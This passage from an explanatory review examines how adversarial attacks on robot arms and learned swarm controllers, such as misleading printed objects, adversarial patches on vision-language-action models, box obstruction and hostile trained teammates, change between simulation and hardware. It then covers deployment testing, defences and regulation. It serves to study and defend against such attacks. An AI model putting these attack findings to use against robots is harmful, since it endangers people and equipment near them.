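*Beyond the Patch* provides some direct evidence that sensing conditions can weaken an attack. It used patterned objects that drew a camera-guided robot arm away from its target. In simulation, dim light lowered the arm's failure rate from 81% to 72%, while sensor noise lowered it by less than a percentage point. On the real arm, fixed dim or bright light also made little difference in the same setting, but continually changing light cut the failure rate from 73% to 50%. A simulator that varies the lighting only between runs would miss most of that drop.

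### Delay and lost messages

Many simulators wait for the controller. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the simulated physics advances only after the policy has returned an action, so the action seems to take effect at once. A real robot keeps moving while its computer works. At speed $v$ and with a total delay $\tau$, it travels

$$d = v\tau$$

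before its command takes effect. For a robot driving at 10 cm per second with a delay of 200 milliseconds, that is 2 cm.

Those 2 cm can put either the attacker or the victim at a disadvantage. An attacker that has learned to swerve just as a victim commits to a turn will swerve late and may miss its chance. If an attacker cuts across 5 cm ahead of a victim that needs 4 cm to stop, the victim will stop in time without the delay, but with the delay it will need 6 cm and hit the attacker. Delay should therefore weaken attacks that rely on precise timing more than attacks that simply take away the victims' time to react.

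Updating a robot's policy more often doesn't necessarily help. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) tested a learned multi-robot policy at 20 to 120 updates per second, while the robots' laser scanners delivered 34.2 measurements per second. At the highest rate, the policy acted on each scan three or four times. The effect of update rate in simulation did not carry over to the physical robots, which also had delays from communication, position estimates and motor control.

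Simulators also often leave out lost messages. *EgoSwarm* (2026) tested a learned swarm policy with 30% of messages lost and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds. Average success over three tasks fell from 72.2% to 66.7%. This suggests the policy is fairly tolerant, but the percentages are consistent with only 30 runs per task. If so, the difference is five runs out of 90, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20 percentage points.

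Message loss had a clearer effect in *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024), where physical robots had to agree on a decision by exchanging messages. As the swarm grew from five robots to ten, packet loss rose from zero to 7.5%, and the robots' beliefs began to diverge. A single robot that decided early could then push the others to consensus, because each robot that followed it added to the pressure on the rest.

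No robot in that swarm was hostile, but a hostile one could exploit the same feedback. Packet loss would make such an attack stronger on hardware than in a simulator where every message arrives. If an attacker tampers with messages, however, randomly losing 30% of all messages also removes 30% of the altered ones. Whether this weakens the attack depends on how much more the victims then rely on the messages that still arrive.

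### Motors, friction and contact

Simulated motors usually produce the commanded force immediately and exactly. Real motors respond with a delay, do not respond to very small commands, and weaken as the battery drains. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, which makes it perform worse on hardware. This applies to attackers as well as victims, because an attacker trained to cause harm will exploit any error in the simulated physics that helps it do so.

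Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, measured the effect of simplified motion in four tasks for teams of 3 to 18 drones. They trained policies in a fast simulator that treats each drone as a point, then tested them in a detailed simulator built to match real Crazyflie drones. A real drone has to tilt before it moves sideways, and policies trained without its full dynamics tend to over-correct. To fix this, they recorded single drones flying in the detailed simulator and trained a network to predict the missing acceleration $\Delta a$. The fast simulator then used $a + \Delta a$ instead of its own estimate $a$.

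Teams trained with the correction outperformed uncorrected teams in all 24 combinations of task and team size. In a task that involved flying in a circle, the researchers also made each drone 20% heavier. As the team grew from three drones to twelve, the uncorrected policy's score fell from −147 to −398, while teams recalibrated for the heavier drones scored between −66 and −180. In normal conditions, training with about five minutes of recorded single-drone flight brought performance within 10–15% of the level reached with the full set of recordings.

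All these tests were in simulators, so they don't measure how drones would perform in the air. They suggest that the same error in each drone's motion can reduce a large team's performance more than a small team's, and a large team could then have little room for further error when it is attacked. Because the correction comes from drones flying alone, it omits how they affect each other, such as when one drone's rotors push air down onto another. An attacker that flies close to its victims affects them through these forces.

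Contact between wheeled robots is just as hard to simulate. In the default simulator that Mattson and colleagues used, collisions had no friction, so robots could slide along walls and past each other. They searched in this simulator for collective behaviours among eight robots with very simple controllers, and found wall-following and milling, in which all the robots circle the centre of the group. Neither behaviour worked on real robots, which stuck to the walls or blocked each other in head-on collisions.

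The researchers then corrected the simulator to include the lower speed limit, the friction they observed and the shape of the bumpers added to the robots. About 70% of the 30 behaviours found with the corrected simulator worked on the robots at the first attempt, compared with 22% of the 18 found with the default one. Because the researchers judged success by how the whole swarm behaved and made all the corrections together, it's unclear which correction mattered most. The difference is still large enough to show that searching in an uncorrected simulator mostly finds behaviours that real robots can't reproduce.

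Attacks are found by the same kind of search, so one that depends on sliding past a victim would probably fail on hardware, as milling did. But an attacker that only had to bump into another robot would have done more damage to the physical robots than to their frictionless simulated versions before Mattson and colleagues added the bumpers, because a collision could jam a robot's wheels and cause a pile-up.

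### Smoothing and safety layers

Between a policy and the motors there is usually more software. A low-pass filter, which smooths rapid changes, can take the form

$$c_t = (1-\beta)\,c_{t-1} + \beta\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's command, $c_t$ is what the motors receive, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the motors follow. With $\beta = 0.2$, an attack that changes one command changes the motors' input by only 20% of the intended amount. If the attack lasts four steps, the share rises to 59%, and after ten it is 89%. Smoothing therefore protects against brief attacks but does little against persistent ones. It also adds delay, so a victim takes longer to recover when a persistent attack ends.

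*Beyond the Patch* provides simulated evidence that persistence matters, although there it depended on the camera's view rather than a filter. An object designed to keep pulling the arm towards itself made 82% of attempts fail. An object designed only to make the arm's actions wrong made 15% fail, because the arm recovered as soon as the object left the camera's view.

Safety layers can change a robot's behaviour much more abruptly. Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, trained controllers to imitate demonstrations of collective behaviour and ran them on three TurtleBot 4 robots. The real robots had a protection layer that the simulator lacked. Whenever the layer detected a possible collision, it overrode the controller and turned the robot on the spot until the way was clear.

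The layer made two of the five tasks harder. Robots that were supposed to gather stopped further apart than in simulation, and robots that were supposed to drive as fast as possible lost speed by turning away from each other. In a third task, holding a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the robots did better on hardware than in simulation. The controllers had learned this task badly and alternated between stopping and driving, so the layer's extra stops may have lowered an excessive average speed towards the target. The layer had little effect on the two remaining tasks, standing still and spreading out, which rarely brought robots together.

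The simulation and hardware tests differed in more than the protection layer. The real arena was half the size of the simulated one, which would cause more encounters by itself, and the real controllers chose actions ten times a second instead of once a second. Each policy had only one run on the robots. Kraus and Kuckling's explanation fits the pattern across tasks well, but the experiment can't separate the layer's effect from that of the smaller arena.

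A safety layer like this would block an attack that needs a collision, because the victim would turn away first. But it could help an attacker that only wants to waste the victims' time, since every close approach makes a victim stop working and turn. The drones in *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) followed a similar rule, pausing briefly when another drone came too close. The eight e-pucks in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also had a safety layer, which used their infrared sensors. Such layers are common in laboratories, so an attack simulated without one is tested on robots that behave differently from the physical ones.

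### Victims with less margin

Hardware can also leave the victims closer to failure before the attack begins. The extreme case is the undefended MADDPG team, which never gathered on real e-pucks with a hostile robot present and may not have gathered without one. A simple hypothetical model shows why the attack's effect can then be larger or smaller than in simulation.

Suppose a team succeeds if its safety margin is larger than a random disturbance. The disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In simulation the margin is 2, and the attack always reduces it by 1. Moving to hardware reduces it by a further amount $h$, so the success rates are

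$$P_{\text{clean}} = \Phi(2-h), \qquad P_{\text{attacked}} = \Phi(1-h),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that the disturbance is below the value in brackets.

| Invented model | Success without attack | Success with attack | Attack effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation ($h=0$) | 98% | 84% | 14 |
| Hardware slightly harder ($h=1$) | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| Hardware much harder ($h=3$) | 16% | 2% | 14 |
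| Hardware nearly unworkable ($h=4$) | 2% | 0% | 2 |

The attack does the same thing to the team in every row, but its effect on the team's success varies. The effect more than doubles when running on hardware removes some of the team's margin, and almost vanishes when the team would fail even without the attack. The third row is the most misleading because the transfer ratio is exactly 1 even though the real team hardly ever succeeds.

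### Attacks on single robots in both settings

Researchers have compared simulation and hardware more closely for attacks on single robot arms than for most attacks on swarms. The best numbers come from *Beyond the Patch*, which tested two printed objects with a Fetch robot in two settings, using 30 real trials for each combination and 500 simulated episodes per condition. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the trial counts.

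| Setting and object | Arm fails, simulation | Arm fails, hardware | 95% interval, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can as target, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 56–86% |
| Soup can as target, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| Cube-shaped target, cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 42–75% |
| Cube-shaped target, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 46–78% |

With the soup can, the attack caused a failure rate on hardware about nine tenths of that in simulation, and the difference could be chance. With the cube-shaped target, the hardware rate was about three quarters of the simulated rate, which lies outside the interval for the hardware result. The researchers attribute the drops to lighting, shadows and print quality. These causes are plausible, but they don't explain why the drop was three times as large for the cube as for the can.

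These are failure rates under attack, so they can include failures the attack didn't cause. In simulation, the researchers started only from positions where the arm could reach its target without the attack, so the object caused nearly all the failures there. They report no hardware trials without the object. If the real arm would have missed the cube-shaped target 20% of the time anyway, the attack's effect on hardware was 40 percentage points instead of 60, or about half the simulated effect.

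In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They designed each patterned patch using one model and tested it on others. In a simulator, a patch trained on simulated images cut one victim model's success rate from 98% to 6%, while a patch trained on video of real robots cut it only to 40%.

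Both tests ran in the simulator, although the paper labels the second result "physical". The researchers designed the two patches using different training images and different models, one adapted to simulated tasks and the other trained on data from real robots. Lu and colleagues explain that physical transfer is harder because real scenes have more clutter, blur and distortion, and because smooth trajectories and mechanical redundancy let a real arm compensate for some bad decisions. The difference in images fits their data, although the change of model may account for some of the gap. The arm's ability to compensate may well matter on hardware, but it can't explain a gap between two simulated tests.

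Their test on a real robot gave the opposite impression. The patch made the robot fail all nine runs, three on each of three tasks. The researchers show successful runs without the patch but don't say how often the robot failed without it. They also report no runs with an ordinary patch of the same size. A few would have shown whether covering part of the image was enough to cause the nine failures. It probably wasn't, because in simulation a patch of random noise lowered another model's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%.

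A third kind of attack obstructs the robot instead of deceiving it. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) placed boxes to block as many of a robot arm's possible movements as they could. The attack needs the arm's geometry and a view of the scene, but not the path-planning software. With five boxes, none of three standard planners found a path in any of three simulated scenes, with 500 runs per combination. With three boxes, the planners succeeded in 22% to 65% of runs.

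The researchers then tried the attack on a real arm of a different model, using a depth camera to map the scene. They write that the planner "consistently" failed with three and five boxes, and that this closely mirrored the simulation. The five-box result did match, but consistent failure with three boxes would be a stronger result than in simulation, where the planners often found a way through. The paper doesn't say how many real trials the researchers ran, so the difference could easily be chance. If the planner's true success rate were 30%, it would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

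### Which of these lessons apply to swarms

Blocking should transfer well between simulation and hardware for robot teams too, because a robot in a doorway obstructs others whatever the friction or delay. The Pi-pucks used this kind of attack when they stood in front of a landmark. Attacks on swarms should also need to persist, because any robot with smooth controls or a moment to recover can recover from a brief disturbance. In the arm tests in *Beyond the Patch*, changing the target alone tripled the loss, so a swarm experiment with one task and one arena can't show how much an attack's effect varies.

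The percentages themselves can't be applied to a swarm. An attack on an arm passes through one camera or one planner, and the object or box causing it stays the same size and shape on hardware. A hostile robot has motors and sensors of its own, which may work worse than in simulation. Its influence may also have to pass from one teammate to the next. If each robot passes on a fraction $r$ of the disturbance it receives, the share left after $k$ robots is

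$$r^k.$$

After three robots, about half of the disturbance is left if $r = 0.8$, but it has grown by 73% if $r = 1.2$. A change of hardware that moves $r$ from just below 1 to just above it could therefore make a fading disturbance grow, and no test on a single arm would reveal that. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that any mismatch with reality is amplified in a closed loop, where a robot's actions affect what it senses next. In a swarm, every robot is also part of its neighbours' loops.

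Robots in a swarm can also compensate for each other, which a single robot arm cannot do. In the drone study with the pausing rule, the researchers disabled one of two pursuers partway through a chase. The other switched from blocking the target to following it directly, while the disabled drone, though stationary, still restricted where the target could go.

### How much a few trials can prove

Hardware experiments often report that an attack worked every time. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% one-sided confidence:

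$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Successes | Lowest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with an attack that fails more often than it works. The nine task failures that Lu and colleagues recorded come from three different tasks, so although they seem like stronger evidence, a rate of 72% would apply only to that mix of tasks. If one task is much easier to disrupt than the others, three runs give little information about each. Repeated runs from the same starting position are also less informative than independent ones.

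Measuring an attack effect takes many more trials, because it needs runs without the attack too. When success rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between $n$ attacked runs and $n$ clean ones is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 44 percentage points for ten runs with the attack and ten without, and 25 points for 30 of each. If an attack lowers success by 40 points in simulation, detecting a quarter less effect on hardware requires a margin of at most 10 points, or about 190 runs of each kind. Fewer runs would be needed if the score varied less than a success-or-failure result, or if runs were paired by starting positions.

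Ranking two attacks can take far fewer runs, because it needs no clean runs. Ten paired trials on e-pucks were enough to rank AMI above rival attacks, as in simulation. But the ranking can stay the same while the size of the effect changes. This happened even within a simulator when Lu and colleagues tested adversarial patches. Their own patch was the strongest whether they trained it on simulated or real images, but the victim succeeded seven times as often against the version trained on real images.

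Small differences in rank are still unreliable. In *Beyond the Patch*, the cylinder beat the cube in both settings, in simulation and on hardware, but each hardware win was by one trial out of 30. Rankings are also more likely to change when the attacks rely on different things. An attack that needs precise timing could beat a simple blocking attack in simulation but lose to it on robots with a 200-millisecond delay, because the delay hurts the timed attack and barely affects the blocking one.

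## What the evidence means for deploying learned multi-robot controllers

Most of the attacks described so far target robots that choose their own movements by reacting to their neighbours. Whether the results apply to robots already in use depends on how those robots are controlled. A central computer mainly directs the robots in Amazon's warehouses, and drones in light shows follow a script.

### What is learned in working systems

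Francis (2025) reported in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* that Amazon passed a million warehouse robots in mid-2025 and introduced DeepFleet, a set of neural networks trained on its robots' movements. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a central coordinator that gives the robots their tasks, while the networks forecast where the robots will go next. One version resembles a decentralised policy because it predicts each robot's next move partly from its 30 nearest neighbours, but it does not command the robots.

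Amazon's researchers tested 60-second forecasts on seven warehouse floors excluded from training. The best version's estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%, but its predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, even after adjusting for timing. Such forecasts can help manage traffic but are much too coarse to prevent collisions between robots.

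It is less clear how much the networks decide, but DeepFleet probably advises the coordinator more than it replaces it. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* credits DeepFleet with a 10% gain in efficiency and says it can already help assign tasks and choose routes. But the article also describes congestion forecasting as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal, and Francis reported the 10% as an expected gain.

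A hostile robot on such a floor would struggle to copy AMI's attacker and lure its neighbours away, because their destinations come from the coordinator. It could still stop in a busy aisle. Because the networks learned from ordinary warehouse traffic, their forecasts might then be wrong, and the coordinator could send more robots into the jam. The likely harm is delay, as long as something other than the forecasts keeps the robots apart. An attacker who broke into the coordinator would not need a hostile robot.

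Proteus, an Amazon robot that works among people, uses more learned software. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that large neural networks give Proteus "vision and decision-making capabilities", while laser scanning supports its navigation. The printed objects that misled a camera-guided robot arm are more relevant to Proteus than the attacks on e-pucks. If its learned decisions include how to react to other robots, the hostile-teammate results are also relevant.

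Light shows are at the other extreme. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a typical design in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, its report on a 2023 show in Melbourne. Each drone flew independently through a list of timed positions, sometimes only 1.5 metres from the next drone, and had no sensors for avoiding the others. The ATSB calls this a swarm, but because the drones did not react to one another, a hostile drone could not have misled its neighbours, although it could have hit them.

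| System | What decides the movements | Learned part | Closest laboratory attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's drive units | Central coordinator | Traffic forecasts | Blocking the way |
| Amazon's Proteus | Largely the robot itself | Vision and decision-making | Misleading objects, perhaps hostile teammates |
| Melbourne light show | Script of timed positions | None in the flight plan | False positions |

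Military drone teams and delivery fleets may work differently, so these examples do not rule out that learned swarm controllers are in use.

### Accidents and hostile interference

Three drone show failures have led to safety investigations. In Melbourne in July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. In Orlando in December 2024, several drones lost control and fell, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, and one seriously injured a child. In Sydney on 25 May 2026, 89 drones hit the water or the ground, and the ATSB opened an investigation that it expected to finish by the end of the year (ATSB, 2026).

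Investigators or operators have offered an ordinary explanation for each. The ATSB attributed the Melbourne losses to wind at more than twice the drones' limit. It also considered GPS spoofing, but the positions on the operator's screen matched the security-camera footage, and spoofed positions would not have. The US board concluded that several preventable errors led to the Orlando accident (FOX 35 Orlando, *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash*, 2026).

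The Sydney case is less settled. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) quotes the operator, Skymagic, which blamed an unexpected change in radio conditions after take-off. The change made the drones' positions less accurate, and some began emergency landings. Skymagic found no early sign of foul play but had not ruled it out.

Even deliberate radio interference would not have been an attack on a learned controller. Jamming drowns out a signal and software intrusion gives someone control of a computer, so either can stop a robot whatever kind of policy it runs. A useful test is whether the attack would do the same harm to a hand-written policy that receives the same inputs. If it would, the attack does not depend on learning. AMI may well depend on it, since it trains the attacker to exploit the victims' particular reactions, but nobody ran it against a hand-written team.

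None of the three accidents is known to have involved an attack on a learned controller. That is weak evidence about how often such attacks happen, because light shows offer little learned behaviour to exploit, and the three cases are no guide to wartime jamming or warehouse break-ins. Such attacks could also be hard to recognise. If a hostile robot in the team attacks only through how it drives, it leaves no forged message behind, so an operator might well record the result as a malfunction.

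### Testing a controller before deployment

A developer who plans to deploy a learned swarm can start by training a hostile teammate against the finished controller. AMI needed about a million interactions with its victims, which is practical for ten robots in a fast simulator but much less so for a large fleet. According to Amazon Science, simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computation. At real-time speed and one decision per second, a million steps would take 11.6 days for each attacker. A learned forecaster such as DeepFleet could replace the simulator, but it would be least reliable around a hostile robot, because nothing in ordinary traffic resembles one.

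A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. If one training run has a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, five independent runs would all miss it 17% of the time, and ten would all miss it 3% of the time. The developer should keep some attackers for the final test only, because controllers trained against attacks tend to resist only the attack patterns used in training, as Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *ARMOR*.

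The next step is to run the robots on hardware, with and without the attack. Measuring a moderate loss of attack effect can take about 190 runs of each kind. At five minutes a run, including resetting the robots, this takes about 32 hours for one attack, one task and one swarm size. Few developers will do this for every combination. Fewer runs, paired by starting position, can still reveal an attack that makes the team fail outright.

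An intermediate stage can save some of this time. *SwarmBox* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2026) presents software that runs the same swarm program in a simulator, then in a simulation on real flight-control hardware, and finally in flight. The middle stage exposes timing problems without risking a crash. Lee, Lee and Kim argue that running identical code eliminates the "structural" gap between simulation and reality. It does eliminate differences in the software, but the wind and sensors still differ. A developer could run an attack at all three stages to see where its effect changes.

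SwarmBox also combines the drones' logs into one timeline. Its developers saw the need for this when they adapted a flocking program that others had flown on 30 drones. One drone kept misbehaving, and they couldn't easily tell whether the fault lay in the flocking rule, their new software or the flight controller. A hostile neighbour would add a fourth possible cause, and a shared timeline would show what each robot was reacting to.

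Swarm size needs its own tests. The night before the Melbourne show, the crew flew ten drones to a height of 10 metres, hovered them briefly and landed them. The next evening, 500 drones flew much higher, in stronger wind than any measured at ground level. The crew designed the ten-drone test mainly to look for radio interference, so it could not have revealed how the full group would behave. In simulated attacks, too, larger swarms failed more often, partly because they were more crowded. A developer can separate the effects of size and crowding by testing 5, 10 and 15 robots first in an arena of fixed size, then in arenas that grow with the team. Both series can share the same ten-robot setup, so this takes five configurations.

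Few laboratories can run hundreds of robots, so the practical alternative is to check the simulator against hardware at several small swarm sizes and then rely on it for larger ones. This works only if larger swarms don't introduce new problems, but they easily could. For example, drones could disturb their neighbours by pushing air down, or the radio channel could fill up.

The last test is to retrain the attacker with data from the real robots, a step that the e-puck experiments did not include. A developer could record the real team, use the recordings to correct the simulator, train a new attacker there and test it in the arena. The recordings need to include close encounters between robots. The new attacker may still exploit anything the recordings did not capture, and each extra round takes more hardware time.

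### Layers that do not depend on predicting the attack

Testing can always miss an attack, so a swarm also needs protection that doesn't depend on predicting what the attacker will do. The five layers below cover different routes of attack, but none fully protects against a hostile teammate.

| Layer | Hostile teammate | Altered messages | False measurements | Outside robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
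| Message authentication | No protection | Stops them while keys stay secret | No protection | No protection |
| Position checks | Catch false reports, not hostile driving | Catch large position errors | Catch large position errors | No protection |
| Limit on each neighbour's influence | Weakens luring | Weakens lies about one robot | Weakens errors about one robot | Helps if victims treat it as a neighbour |
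| Collision filter | Prevents crashes, not luring | Works if it measures distances itself | Fails if it uses the false data | Prevents crashes, not delay |
| Safe stop | Limits harm after detection | Limits harm after detection | Limits harm, if stopping needs no position | Limits harm, but ends the mission |

Authentication matters even more in a centrally commanded fleet than between equal robots. The Melbourne ground station could switch every connected drone to a new flight mode with one command, so a forged command could do far more harm than a forged report from one drone. An authentication tag, unlike a parity bit, would stop an outsider from forging commands, but it would not stop an intruder who already controls the station.

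#### Comparing reports with measurements

If robots report their positions, a neighbour with its own range sensor can check them. Robot $i$ measures its distance $\hat d_{ij}$ to robot $j$ and raises an alarm when

$$\big|\,\hat d_{ij} - \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert\,\big| > \eta,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$ are the reported positions and $\eta$ is the error the team tolerates. One robot's check leaves a gap, because $j$ could falsely report any other point at the same distance. On a flat floor, three checkers that are not in a line close that gap.

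The tolerance $\eta$ is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If $\eta$ is three times the typical sensor error and the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest report fails 0.27% of checks. Ten robots that each check nine neighbours ten times a second make 900 checks a second, so they would raise more than two false alarms a second. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce this to one false alarm in about 16 hours if errors were independent, but errors are often correlated, so false alarms would be more common. An attacker can also avoid detection by staying just inside the tolerance.

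ARMOR is a learned method related to this check, designed for single drones. During training, one network is given the attacked sensor, the size of the error and its duration, and summarises the drone's condition for the policy. A second network learns to reproduce that summary from recent sensor readings alone, and only the second runs in flight. Dash and colleagues report that the method also copes with types of attack absent from its training. Training still requires examples of some attacks, so the method reduces the need to predict the attack but does not remove it.

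#### Limiting what one neighbour can do

In the consensus protocol, a neighbour's pull grows with distance, so a robot in the far corner has the most influence. A developer can cap each pull at a length $c$:

$$\dot{x}^i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \min\!\Big(1, \frac{c}{\lVert x^j - x^i \rVert}\Big)\,(x^j - x^i).$$

Suppose nine loyal robots have gathered and a hostile one stays 10 metres away. With a cap of 1 metre, the hostile robot's pull on each of them is one tenth as strong. But the pulls among the loyal robots cancel out across the group, so the group still drifts towards the hostile robot, more slowly than without the cap but to the same place.

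Ignoring the most distant neighbour would stop the drift in this example. This does little harm when robots are gathering, because a loyal straggler still drives towards the rest. In a search, however, the distant robot may be the one that has found something. Capping inputs is less reliable for a learned policy, because a neural network can react strongly to a small change, so the developer has to cap each neighbour's effect on the output. Voting can limit a robot's influence on a shared decision, but it does not limit how that robot moves.

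#### Collision filters and false distances

A collision filter sits between the policy and the motors. One common form, the control barrier function, limits how quickly two robots can approach each other:

$$\dot d \ge -\kappa\,(d - d_s),$$

where $d$ is their distance, $d_s$ is the smallest safe distance and $\kappa$ sets how early the filter reacts. With $\kappa = 1$ per second and $d_s = 20$ cm, robots 1 metre apart may close at 80 cm per second, and robots 30 cm apart at only 10 cm per second. The rule does not depend on why the policy wants to approach, so it works against luring, altered messages and plain errors in training, provided the robots can brake hard enough.

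Like the safety module in GLAS, the filter depends on correct distances. Dash and colleagues raise a similar objection to such filters on single drones, where a slowly growing GPS error can lead to a dangerous path while each action appears safe. A filter that measures distance with the robot's own sensor is harder to fool than one that calculates it from shared GPS positions.

#### Stopping safely

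In Melbourne, the first position errors appeared about 15 seconds after take-off. The pilot let the flight continue and then sent a first command without selecting any aircraft, so more than a minute passed before a command to hold position reached the drones. By then, more than half the drones were reporting errors. Holding position could not help drones that the wind was already pushing out of place, and the ATSB notes that sending them all home was likely to cause collisions.

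Automatic stopping is faster but can also be dangerous. Skymagic says drones in Sydney started emergency landings because their positions had become unreliable. The company says none left the safety boundary, but a witness quoted by Nelson reported seeing drones hit a marina within metres of people. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, argue that an autonomous aircraft in trouble has to find possible landing places, choose the least risky and still be able to reach it. This is hardest when the fault affects the sensors the aircraft needs to make that choice.

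A warehouse robot has an easier task because it can halt, although a halted robot may block an aisle. In either case, an attacker who can trigger a stop can end the mission without causing a crash. Developers therefore have to decide how much evidence a robot needs before it stops, and test the stop while the whole team is moving.

### What the rules ask for

The Melbourne operator flew under an approval from Australia's aviation regulator that set limits, such as a maximum height of 120 metres. The crew moved the show above that limit to clear a boat's mast. The ATSB found that this and other breaches did not contribute to the accident. It recommended wind alerts and better training on software changes. These measures suit an accident caused by wind but would do little against an attacker. Mejias and Roberts observe that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures through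 testing, certification and backup systems, and pay far less attention to what an aircraft does after a failure.

European product law addresses attackers more directly. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks justify it. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of connected products to test their security regularly. Under its original timetable, manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. This approach suits encryption keys and software updates, but a robot in the team that does harm only through the way it drives exploits no flaw in either.

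Of the three laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing attacks on learned controllers. For systems it classes as high-risk, it calls for appropriate measures against inputs designed to make a model err, although these duties did not yet apply in December 2026. A hostile robot's movements could reasonably count as such inputs. None of the three laws specifically requires testing with a trained hostile teammate, or hardware runs with and without an attack. It is harder for a manufacturer to argue that a hostile teammate is not reasonably foreseeable now that researchers have published a working example on ten e-pucks.
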